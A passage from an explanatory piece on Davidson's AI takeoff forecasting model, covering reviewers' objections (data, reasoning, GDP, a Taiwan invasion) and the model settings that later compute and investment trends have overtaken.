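The reviewer who proposed a harsher parallelization penalty also raised objections about data, reasoning, economic growth and Taiwan. The reviewer warned that AI-written text could degrade training data and that lawsuits could restrict the use of copyrighted books, but accepted in the discussion that artificial training data might help if it represented the real world accurately. Another reader replied that better algorithms were needed more urgently than data or chips.

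Later evidence counts against the objection about reasoning. The reviewer argued in 2023 that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, so more compute alone would not let them do demanding work. By late 2024, the best models matched human researchers given about four hours for a machine-learning engineering task. In 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn found that a leading model could match human experts' results on unpublished AI research problems while using less compute. Some of this progress came from new training methods, though, so it does not prove that 2020 algorithms would have been enough.

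The reviewer argued that automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for chips. They later agreed that investors could offset this by spending a larger share of GDP on AI, and that new researchers entering the field could offset some of the diminishing returns.

The last objection concerned TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best AI chips. The reviewer estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by 20 months. A reader answered that new American factories would reduce the danger after about five years. An invasion would delay full automation, but it would lengthen takeoff only if it came after AI had reached 20% automation. It is also one of the few events that could suddenly make chips scarce for experiments, training and AI workers at once.

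### Settings that events have overtaken

Several settings from 2023 no longer fit the evidence. In the original playground, effective compute in the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch later estimated about 12-fold, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency doubles in less than eight months, whereas Davidson had assumed two and a half years. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

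The default settings placed "wake up", the point when AI investment begins to surge, in the mid-2030s. By 2025, companies were already planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, so the surge began about a decade earlier than the model predicted.

The rule for rejecting draws is also out of date. It discards any combination in which AI can already do more than 5% of AI research, but by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. A new analysis would have to discard combinations in which AI still does almost nothing. That would remove many of the highest training requirements and bring the median date of full automation forward. The effect on takeoff time is harder to predict, because AI writing most of the code is also consistent with a wide gap in which the easiest tasks are automated early.

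The forecaster who updated the playground in early 2025 assumed that the best AI of 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research and worked backwards to a training requirement of 2e32 2020-FLOP. The calculation kept Davidson's gap. Estimates of current automation between 1% and 10% seemed equally reasonable. Alternative scenarios put full automation as early as 2026, which has not come true, and as late as 2036.

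Under this method, the gap matters even more once AI can do about 20% of tasks, because it alone then determines the distance to full automation. Better measurements of what AI can do today would narrow the uncertainty about the starting point, but not about the hardest tasks.

Davidson's 2025 range for how easily labour can replace compute is more favourable to rapid software progress than the original, and Epoch's newer trends update the old growth rates. It is unconfirmed whether either has put these figures into the playground's defaults or repeated the 10,000 runs with them. *GATE* is a separate model with its own settings for research returns, the training requirement and how well AI replaces human work. In *GATE*, expanding the stock of chips quickly is costly, an effect the Full Takeoff Model approximates with preset growth rates.
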